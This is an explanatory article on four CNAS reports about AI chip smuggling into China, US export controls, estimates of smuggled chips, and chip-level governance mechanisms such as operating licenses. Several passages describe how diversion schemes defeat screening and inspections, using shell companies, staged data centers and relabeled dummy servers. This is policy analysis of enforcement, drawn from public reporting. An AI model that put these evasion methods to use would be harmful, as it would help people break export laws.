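# The CNAS reports on AI chip smuggling and secure AI chips

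## The four reports, the export controls and how chips get around them

The United States restricts exports, especially to China, of the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Between October 2023 and June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published four linked papers on how to make those restrictions work. Two estimate how many chips smugglers bring into China and propose ways to stop the smuggling, and the other two propose building controls into the chips themselves.

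Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many calculations at once. A controlled AI chip is a data-center AI chip that cannot legally be exported to China or other listed destinations without a US license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. Smuggling, also known as diversion, means moving controlled chips to a forbidden destination or user. It usually happens by re-export, in which a seller ships the chips to a third country and someone there sends them on. Officials try to catch it with end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item is in the right place and with the right user.

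### CNAS, its authors and its funders

The papers come from CNAS's Technology and National Security Program. In 2023 the program described its purpose as exploring the policy challenges of emerging technologies. By the end of 2024 its stated purpose was to help American and allied policymakers "responsibly win and manage the great power competition with China". Both smuggling papers also introduce the AI Safety and Stability Project, a multiyear CNAS effort that covers catastrophic AI failures, the Defense Department's testing of AI systems, Chinese and Russian decision-making about AI, and compute governance, which is the regulation of AI through the hardware it needs. The papers are accordingly concerned with keeping chips from rogue states and terrorists as well as from China's military and intelligence services.

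Tim Fist, an engineer who had worked for an AI hardware company, co-wrote all four reports, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was involved in each. Erich Grunewald of IAPS, a former programmer, wrote the two smuggling papers with Fist. Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers joined Fist for the January 2024 report, which CNAS (2024) announced as a collaboration with IAPS. Fist wrote the December 2024 paper with Vivek Chilukuri, the program's director and a former Senate aide, and Tao Burga, who worked on it during an IAPS fellowship.

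Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization, funded both smuggling papers. Fathom and DALHAP Investments funded the December 2024 paper, with DALHAP's funding coming through the RAND Corporation. CNAS's web summary of the January 2024 report doesn't list a funder. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the proposals are the authors' own.

In order of publication:

- October 24, 2023. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Fist and Grunewald ask how many controlled chips smugglers could bring into China if they made a concerted effort, and which countermeasures would be worth their cost.
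- January 8, 2024. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers ask whether governments could put their rules about AI chips into the chips.
- December 11, 2024. In CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), Fist, Burga and Chilukuri ask what Washington should do to develop such hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions in a chip or its housing that help verify or enforce a rule.
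- June 11, 2025. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, ask how many chips smugglers actually brought in during 2024, and what government and industry should do about it.

### Why governments control chips

Chips are easier to control than AI models. Anyone who has a model's files can copy them, but a chip is a physical object with a serial number, which officials can count, stop at a border or go and look for. According to Fist and Grunewald, a leading general-purpose model in 2023 required thousands or even tens of thousands of chips, so enforcement can make a difference without stopping every shipment.

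AI chips come from few firms. Grunewald and Fist put the market share of Nvidia, the Californian chip designer, at 80 to 95 percent. The supply chain for the most advanced chips runs through a handful of allied countries; the January 2024 report singles out Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Unlike highly enriched uranium, chips are computers, so a designer can add a function that helps a chip's owner prove where the chip is.

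The control point weakens over time, though, because chips and algorithms both improve and a given AI capability needs less hardware each year. CNAS's December 2024 paper concludes that controls meant to deny a capability must therefore cover a growing number of products and increasingly burden harmless buyers. It also says that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country, which is why the controls apply to whole countries and classes of chip with little regard to the user.

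### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act lets the bureau keep a list of controlled items and require authorization to export them, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. BIS may also change its rules without first inviting public comment. How hard a license is to get depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, applicants should expect refusal. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application. Under a presumption of approval, licenses are easy to get, but the government still learns who is buying.

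The AI chip controls began on October 7, 2022, when BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and computers containing them to China. The limits were based on performance, and Nvidia designed products to fit under them. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with only 10 to 30 percent less computing performance, according to Grunewald and Fist. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its V3 and R1 language models on H800s.

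BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 rule, closed that route. It also extended the license requirement to dozens more countries that the US government suspected of passing chips to China. From November 17, 2023, exporters needed a license to supply any company headquartered in China, even at an address outside China. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated this last point, which suggests that some exporters had missed or doubted it.

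Nvidia could still sell China the H20, a much weaker chip, and Reuters reported that it shipped a million of them in 2024. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 as well, and Nvidia faced a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The gap in capability between the banned chips and those available in China is a strong reason to smuggle. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that the best banned chip was about seven times as capable for AI training as the best chip that could legally be exported to China, and two to three times as capable as the best Chinese design.

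The US government then began to loosen the controls. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses for the H20, and in December President Trump said that the far more powerful H200 could go to China too. BIS put the H200 decision into a rule on January 15, 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP, BIS's measure of computing power) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sales will not delay American orders and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. A US laboratory independent of both parties must test samples from each shipment. The rule relaxes the controls only for direct exports from the United States. Re-exports from third countries and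 sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still face a presumption of denial.

US export licenses did not bring quick deliveries, because Beijing also required import licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first arrivals in August 2026, a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent. James wrote that US licenses allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. According to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

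The latest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, tightens the controls on third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule now requires a license for controlled chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS cited the risk of diversion there. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.

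The rule also covers renting computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips it could not lawfully buy, as long as they were in someone else's foreign data center. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center, or a linked group of them, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. At the January rule's limit of 21,000 per chip, that is about 570 chips, well short of the thousands that Fist and Grunewald thought a leading model required. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

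BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. The rule also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that BIS declined to enforce from that May. As of December 2026, an American exporter may apply for a license to sell H200-class chips to China, but applications for stronger chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, still face a presumption of denial.

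### From Nvidia to the end user

Nvidia typically sells its AI chips to partner companies such as Supermicro, which build the chips into servers, usually with eight GPUs each. The server makers sell to AI laboratories and cloud providers, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. The buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate large orders together. Nvidia sees much less of what happens further down the chain, and Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens there, after the distributors have sold the chips.

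BIS leaves most of the screening to the sellers, who check buyers against the Entity List, the bureau's list of blacklisted organizations, and watch for red flags. To get a name that isn't on the list, a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Investigators may take years to expose that company and add it to the list.

The law gives sellers little reason to investigate their customers closely. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a willful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. A seller that investigates closely may learn something that makes the next sale a crime, a risk it can avoid by doing the minimum. In December 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations urged BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations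 when their failure to follow up on red flags leads to diversion.

Chip sellers also have some reason to prevent smuggling. Nvidia says a black market in its chips would hurt the company, and Grunewald and Fist warned that widespread smuggling might lead BIS to extend its ban to the countries that chips pass through. The November 2026 license requirement for five such countries is a milder version of that outcome. But the threat matters mostly to Nvidia, which has the most sales to lose. A small reseller in Malaysia or Singapore keeps the profit on a suspicious order and bears almost none of the cost to the market. BIS has since told exporters to trace end users down the supply chain and has published red flags for resellers and distributors. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (July 2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, still found gaps in enforcement.

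### A shipment through Malaysia

The best-documented example in the CNAS papers comes from the technology news site The Information, which in August 2024 described several large smuggling operations. Its reporters interviewed eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and authorized distributors, and reviewed procurement documents. Grunewald and Fist retell one of the cases step by step.

A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, then the most advanced AI GPU Nvidia sold, through a broker in Malaysia. The order was worth $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. The broker helped the company hide its nationality and set up a shell company in Malaysia, which had its own website and a local email address. The broker also paid for space at a data center in the same country. The GPUs went there first, where any Nvidia staff who came to inspect would find them. Some weeks later, the smugglers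 shipped them to the buyer in China.

Each part of the scheme was meant to get past a particular safeguard. A new company is not on any blacklist, and a Malaysian one does not trigger the rule about Chinese headquarters. The website and email address were meant to satisfy a salesperson who looked the customer up, and the rented racks were meant to pass a site visit. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from another Washington think tank, divides smuggling into initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, port exit and transshipment. Nearly all the deceit that Grunewald and Fist describe in the Malaysian case took place during procurement. After the sale, the chips could travel to Malaysia as ordinary cargo, and they were far from any American customs officer by the time anyone sent them to China.

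The story comes from a single outlet, which relied partly on the word of smugglers, and Grunewald and Fist don't name the buyer or the broker in their retelling. Other evidence fits the pattern. Singapore has charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers. The servers went to Malaysia, and the authorities suspect that their final destination was not the one declared. A total of 2,400 chips would also not be exceptional if Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 is anywhere near right.

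Some of the rules have changed since. An American exporter could now apply to sell H100s directly to China, because the chip is weaker than the H200. A shipment to a Malaysian firm without an American parent would need a license, so BIS would see the buyer's name before the chips left, although a carefully prepared shell company might still pass the review. C4ADS (2026) reported in September, before the new requirement took effect, that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through Southeast Asia. An inspector who visited the Malaysian data center during the weeks when the GPUs were there would have found none missing, and only a second visit would have exposed the fraud. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, BIS had one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australasia.

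## Counting smuggled chips and inspecting exported ones

BIS does not know how many controlled chips have reached China. According to Grunewald and Fist, Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what the bureau can investigate inside the country. Outside researchers could trace American chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers collected the hardware, but they have no servers from Chinese data centers to examine. Every figure for smuggled AI chips is therefore an estimate based on indirect evidence.

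### The 2023 forecast

In October 2023 there was little evidence of AI chip smuggling. Reporters had found small underground markets in Shenzhen, and a video on Chinese social media showed someone with four H100s. In a CNAS paper that month, Fist and Grunewald guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, or plausibly the low thousands. They thought most smugglers were independent entrepreneurs rather than state-backed networks.

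Fist and Grunewald expected the trade to grow as AI became a higher priority for China, as the performance gap between banned and legal chips widened, and as more controlled chips went into circulation worldwide. They estimated that China-linked actors could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they aimed for a large scale. The longer study behind the forecast, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, treats whether and when those actors would do so as a separate question. Their simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips, and Fist and Grunewald asked readers to take the numbers mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible. In 2025 they restated the forecast for 2024: if smugglers made a concerted effort, the year's total was as likely as not to exceed 12,500 chips.

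Their ideal ceiling was far lower, at tens or hundreds of chips a year. That is well below what one laboratory needs for a leading model, and China would need several such laboratories to keep pace with the United States.

### A registry and random inspections

The paper's first recommendation was a chip registry, a government record of who owns each exported controlled chip and where it is. Exporters would supply the data under a license with a presumption of approval, and owners would report every chip they resold, lost or destroyed. Every two weeks BIS would pick some chips at random and order their owners to mail them at short notice to one of 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world. Staff there would inspect each chip for tampering, read its identity with a plug-in scanner and check the package receipt to see where it had come from. The owner would get the chip back a day or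 two later. If an owner failed to produce a chip, BIS could investigate that owner and any previous ones.

Inspectors don't need to find every missing chip, because one is enough to start an investigation. Suppose the registry lists S chips and smugglers have taken N of them. A chip drawn at random is still in place with probability 1 − N/S, and n chips drawn at random are all in place with probability (1 − N/S)^n. For a chance p of hitting at least one missing chip, that second probability has to fall to 1 − p. The number of inspections is then

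n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Fist and Grunewald estimated that about 1 million controlled chips were abroad, and wanted 90 percent confidence of noticing if 10,000 had gone missing. With S = 1,000,000, N = 10,000 and p = 0.9, the formula gives 229 inspections. To have that confidence in every six-month period, BIS would need about 460 inspections a year, which Fist and Grunewald rounded to one for every 2,000 chips. For comparison, BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks on goods of all kinds in 2021.

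The program would cost about $11 million a year, almost all of it fixed. Thirty-three staff at $300,000 each account for $9.9 million, and a stock of replacement chips for another $0.8 million. Each inspection costs $200, so doing 5,000 a year would cost only $0.9 million more than doing 500.

The problem is that the paper sets N at 10,000 chips, which is enough for a large training cluster but far above the paper's own ceiling. It doesn't apply the formula to smaller numbers. If smugglers have taken 100 chips out of a million, 229 inspections have about a 2 percent chance of finding one. Reaching 90 percent would take about 23,000 inspections every half-year, or 46,000 a year, while even the paper's full-scale program is designed for 30,000. At $200 each, the extra inspections would still be cheap for the government, but data centers would notice them more. The paper estimates that about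 5 percent of A100s fail each year and argues that inspections would remove far fewer chips than failures do. At 46,000 a year, inspections would remove about as many. A ceiling of 500 missing chips is more manageable, at about 4,600 inspections per half-year, but the number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the stock of exported chips.

Repeated sampling improves the odds of detection because smuggled chips stay missing. At the proposed rate, a ring that took 500 chips every six months would have about a 90 percent chance of being discovered by the end of the third year. BIS could also concentrate on risky buyers, as the authors suggested. If all the smuggled chips were among the riskiest 100,000, finding one of 100 would take 2,300 inspections, a tenth as many. But smugglers set up shell companies to look like safe buyers, so their chips may not be in that group.

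The formula also covers only chips in the registry. In 2023 about a million chips were already abroad, and BIS had no reliable way of knowing where they were supposed to be. Even with a complete registry, smugglers could falsely report chips as broken. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, the owners of a million chips could honestly report up to 50,000 failures a year, so a smuggler could pass off thousands of smuggled chips as failures unless BIS asked for the broken chips.

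A more serious problem is that an inspection is reliable only if each serial number stays with its chip. The Justice Department announced a March 2026 indictment in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which describes thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas that the defendants allegedly placed in warehouses after sending the real ones to China. Before a Commerce Department inspection, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the inspection to December 2025.

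A plug-in scanner would expose a replica that doesn't work. Mailing in a chip is a better test for such replicas than visiting a warehouse, although Fist and Grunewald called on-site inspection the "gold standard". But a smuggler who kept a few working chips in Malaysia could relabel one of them to answer each request, if the chip's number were only a label. An accomplice could also bring the requested chip back from China, since BIS would ask for so few at a time. Fist and Grunewald assumed that a short deadline would make this too hard to do or too easy to detect. Mailing has also become less practical for the newest hardware, which Nvidia sells in integrated systems with as many as 72 GPUs, according to Fortune. By 2025 Grunewald and Fist wrote that smugglers could easily fool manual inspections, and they turned to location verification and a more limited reporting rule.

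### The estimate for 2024

In the same 2025 paper, they estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 controlled chips into China in 2024. That is the median of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and about eleven times the midpoint of their 2023 forecast. On these figures, smuggling supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the AI training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent.

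Much of CNAS's evidence on smuggling comes from journalists. In 2023, reporters found people selling tens of chips at a time. A year later, they found deals for hundreds or thousands, including the Malaysian order and another worth $103 million. Most of the sellers the reporters interviewed said they worked with several distributors and used foreign shell companies and simple disguises, such as labeling a shipment as tea or toys. One Chinese start-up founder guessed that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

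Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites for H100s and H200s and found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for individual GPU cards. Some sellers on one site, Baidu Tieba, said how much stock they had. The average was about 1,200 GPUs for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Multiplying those averages by the number of listings gives 98,400 GPUs, which matches the paper's figure of around 100,000 in stock. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings were likely fake and the biggest sales probably never appeared online. Several brokers may also have advertised the same shipment, so although the listings are good evidence that a market exists, they are a poor way to estimate its size.

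The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that repeatedly draws values at random from assumed ranges and records the results. In the first of its two pathways, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries, and vendors sell them in China. The assumed ranges are 38 to 150 vendors, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

The result depends mostly on sales per vendor. The Wall Street Journal had counted about 70 vendors and verified 25 of them, and news reports collected for the paper suggested that vendors sold about 200 chips a year on average. At that rate, 70 vendors would sell 14,000 chips a year. But 200 chips a year is about 17 a month, the bottom of the paper's assumed range. The geometric midpoints of its ranges for vendors and monthly sales per vendor, about 75 and 130, give about 118,000 chips a year. Neither total appears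 in the paper, but they show that most of the estimate depends on a judgment about sales that no journalist reported.

One reason for that judgment is that reporters had heard of single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. The largest of these equals what 24 vendors would sell in a year at the average rate in press reports. Another reason is that the largest operations may have escaped notice altogether. But the authors concede that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, which would make the typical vendor smaller than press reports suggest. A chip that passes from one vendor to another could also be counted twice.

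In the second pathway, smugglers run real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts. The fronts order chips directly from server makers or chip designers and send some of them on to China. A front has to keep the rest, because an exporter might notice a data center that used little power, had no customers and never asked for maintenance. The model includes one to ten fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 63,000 diverted chips a year. This pathway has little influence on the median because the report gives a 75 percent probability to the first pathway alone and 20 percent to both. The remaining 5 percent covers the possibility that the whole framework is wrong.

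They also warned that they had looked more for ways smuggling could succeed than for ways it could fail, so the model probably understates how hard smuggling is.

### Later estimates and prosecutions

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, covers 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate is that the smuggled chips had as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimate for the number of chips is 466,000. For 2024 alone, Epoch estimates 169,000 chips, which is close to Grunewald and Fist's figure.

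Epoch estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the first, its researchers listed every alleged diversion they could find, about 157,000 chips. They discounted the list for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for undetected cases. A detection rate of 80 percent multiplies the known cases by 1.25, while a rate of 10 percent multiplies them by ten. Epoch used a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and acknowledges that the evidence can't settle the choice. This method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

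The other method, which gave about 700,000, multiplies the number of vendors by sales per vendor. Epoch used Grunewald and Fist's ranges for 2024 but let sales vary by vendor, whereas the original model drew a single average for all vendors. It also allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had restricted the H20. Because Epoch reused the 2024 ranges, the agreement between the two groups is only partly independent. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, also started from Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure.

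The smuggled share of China's computing power depends on what the total includes. Epoch's median estimate is roughly a third. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes computing power that Chinese users reach remotely in foreign data centers, for a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power would be less than a quarter of that total.

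Two cases account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list. One involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to the Bloomberg reporting that Epoch used, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could catalog only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The company denies wrongdoing, and Epoch's range for how many of its chips reached China starts at zero.

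The other is the dummy-server case. The Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of an American server maker that Epoch identifies as Supermicro. According to the indictment, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction and posed as the end user. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Epoch converts the $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips. At the same price, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips. That few weeks' total would exceed the midpoint of the 2023 forecast for all of 2024. Prosecutors did not say what share of the $2.5 billion reached China, and Epoch assumed between half and all of it. The defendants are presumed innocent.

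If the allegations are true, a few large buyers with plausible businesses moved far more chips than the small vendors the press had interviewed. That looks more like the cloud-front pathway, which Grunewald and Fist thought unlikely to matter in 2024. They may have been right about that year, since many of the chips in both cases were Blackwells, which Nvidia launched only in December 2024. Smaller schemes also continue. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors accuse three people of trying to get millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand.

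Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on vendors or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains controlled chips. If the whole gap consisted of smuggled servers at the price in the Supermicro case, about 100,000 chips would have passed through Malaysia. C4ADS studied the buyers, using Chinese government records along with corporate and trade data. It identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach their users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions.

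### Nvidia's statements

Nvidia long disputed that its chips were being smuggled into China. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025) reports that chief executive Jensen Huang said on May 17, 2025, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Huang argued that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily, and that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons. But the schemes in the indictments used freight companies, which can move heavy equipment. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China over a period of weeks that ended shortly before or after Huang's statement.

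Huang reversed this position in December 2026, first in a closed-door interview with House lawmakers, according to Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026), and then in public. He acknowledged before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reported that he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. His explanation was that the supply chain is very complicated, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

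The testimony also raised questions about what Nvidia knew when it issued its denials. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and in June 2025, a month after the "no evidence" remark, it put the company on a "no-sell" list. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The admission does little to narrow the estimates. Huang told the senators that Nvidia was learning about the companies Megaspeed may have worked with "through media reports, just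 as you are".

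## Building controls into the chip

A registry and inspections can show that a chip is missing, but by then it may be running in a Chinese data center. In the January 2024 CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed that American companies design chips that would stop working for owners who broke the terms of sale.

*Secure, Governable Chips* starts with the drawbacks of blanket controls. Because BIS restricts whole countries, American firms lose sales to harmless buyers there. Foreign manufacturers also gain a reason to keep American parts out of their products, while smugglers still get chips. If the chips enforced the rules, BIS could allow sales to a country and cut off only the users who cheated. It could also change the rules quickly, and the paper suggests that the government could put new export regulations into effect through "a simple software update".

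### The security module and the operating license

The design centers on a security module, a small dedicated processor on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs it, is genuine and up to date. Where the terms of sale require it, the module also checks for a current operating license, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. The operating license is separate from the export license BIS grants to a seller, although BIS could make one a condition of the other.

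Another component, the trusted execution environment, is a protected region of the processor whose data and code cannot be read or altered from outside. It allows remote attestation, in which the chip sends a signed statement that lets someone elsewhere verify what firmware or software it is running. A developer could use this to show a regulator how much computation went into training a model without handing over the model or its training data.

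Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys a chip with a 90-day operating license. Near the end of the period, the chip sends the manufacturer a signed request with its identity and firmware version. The manufacturer checks that the registered owner still has the chip and has met the other conditions, then returns a new key that works only on that chip. The security module verifies the key, and the chip runs for another 90 days.

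Now suppose the owner ships the chip to China on day 30. If the manufacturer finds out, it withholds the next key, and the chip stops on day 90, after the buyer has had at most 60 days of use. If the manufacturer doesn't find out, it renews the license as usual. Licensing therefore depends on knowing who has the chip and where it is, so the authors say the system also needs a way to track ownership and, in some settings, inspections. The December 2024 paper suggests combining licenses with location verification.

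The chip in this example needs permission to keep running. A command to stop would be much less reliable, since the owner could disconnect the chip from the network and never receive it. But an honest owner whose connection fails, or whose supplier goes out of business, would lose the use of the chip just as a smuggler would. A shorter license would reduce how long a smuggler could use the chip, but it would also give an honest owner less time to fix such problems.

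The manufacturer can also use licenses to force firmware updates. If researchers find a flaw that would let owners skip the license check, the manufacturer issues corrected firmware and requires it for the next license. Owners who don't install it lose the use of the chip. This works only on chips whose license check is still intact, because a smuggler who has already used the flaw to turn off the check has no reason to install the correction.

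### What existing chips already have

Much of this technology is in commercial use. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorized applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to verify that chips in its data centers have not been compromised. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license. In a demonstration, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorized use of an AI model, according to a January 2024 Wired article excerpted by CNAS (2024).

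Nvidia's H100 is fairly close to the proposed design. According to the December 2024 CNAS paper, Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs verify their firmware and prevent owners from going back to an older version. The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, but its early release in 2023 did not work across several GPUs, and a large training run needs thousands. The chips lack a strong link between a license and the ability to run, as well as protection against their owners.

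That protection is the hard part. Nvidia designed the H100's security for cloud computing, where customers share machines and want to keep their data from one another and from the operator, and it listed "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. An operating license has to resist tampering by someone who owns the chip, can open it in private and may have help from a government laboratory.

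The security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) thinks the iPhone, which has resisted attack fairly well, is a misleading precedent, because a state trying to get around export controls would spend far more than anyone spends on breaking into phones. He judges a mechanism by whether the cost of defeating it rises with the number of chips. If an attack cost $10,000 a chip, the buyer of the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case would have had to pay $24 million on top of the $120 million order. But a flaw in software that all the chips share would cost about as much to exploit on 2,400 of them as on one.

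### From firmware to tamper-proof hardware

How much security a chip needs depends on its owner, and the January 2024 CNAS report distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little desire to cheat, like an established cloud company with a reputation to protect. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner would cheat if it could avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner, such as a smuggler's customer in China, doesn't mind leaving evidence because nobody will inspect the chip.

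*Secure, Governable Chips* proposes building up the defenses in stages. Manufacturers would first put a simple operating license into the firmware of chips already due for export to places with a high risk of smuggling. Next they would make the hardware tamper-evident, so that interference left lasting traces that occasional inspections could find. Later generations would move toward tamper-proof hardware, which would block interference and make inspections less important. At each stage, BIS could allow exports to riskier places. The report also calls for the government to pay outsiders to look for weaknesses, beginning with a public prize for finding flaws in chips already on sale.

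Smuggling fits this sequence poorly because a smuggled chip is in an openly adversarial setting as soon as it reaches its buyer, so it needs the defenses that arrive last. Tamper-evident hardware does little good in a data center that BIS cannot visit. It would help more in third countries, where, before a chip moved on, an inspector could see that someone had opened it.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more optimistic about tamper-evident chips. Ansari argues that ordinary companies would mostly attack the software, which existing techniques can largely protect. States have the equipment to alter the circuits of individual chips, but altering thousands would be uneconomic even for them. Ansari considers it enough if circumvention costs companies and criminals more than compliance, and if a state's interference leaves evidence. The model is the International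 Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the countries concerned. That suits a treaty on AI better than smuggling, since nobody has consented to inspections of smuggled chips.

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, they allowed another four years for the chips to become widespread enough. Had the work begun when the report came out in January 2024, the chips would reach that point between mid-2029 and early 2032. In April 2026 Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

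Chips sold in the meantime will remain outside the system. A manufacturer can offer new firmware for them, but a smuggler won't install a license check voluntarily. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and most of these will probably work until they wear out or become obsolete. Rohlf adds that the mechanism has to be on every chip powerful enough to matter, because buyers who want to avoid it will choose chips without it. *Secure, Governable Chips* argues that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the best chips and could require the mechanism together. Their requirement would not cover chips made in China, which become a better substitute as they improve.

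### Smaller clusters and licenses that run down

The December 2024 CNAS paper covers a wider range of mechanisms. One of them, bandwidth bottlenecking, would limit each chip's high-speed communication to a fixed group of other chips. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. With this limit, a buyer could still run many ordinary programs but couldn't easily use all the chips together for training.

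Fist, Burga and Chilukuri described two ways to limit connections between chips. Each chip could carry an updatable list of approved partners and refuse or slow connections with any others. Alternatively, the chips could count the devices on the high-speed network and slow down if there are too many. They hoped that such limits would make it safe to sell powerful chips to partly trusted buyers, for instance in Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates.

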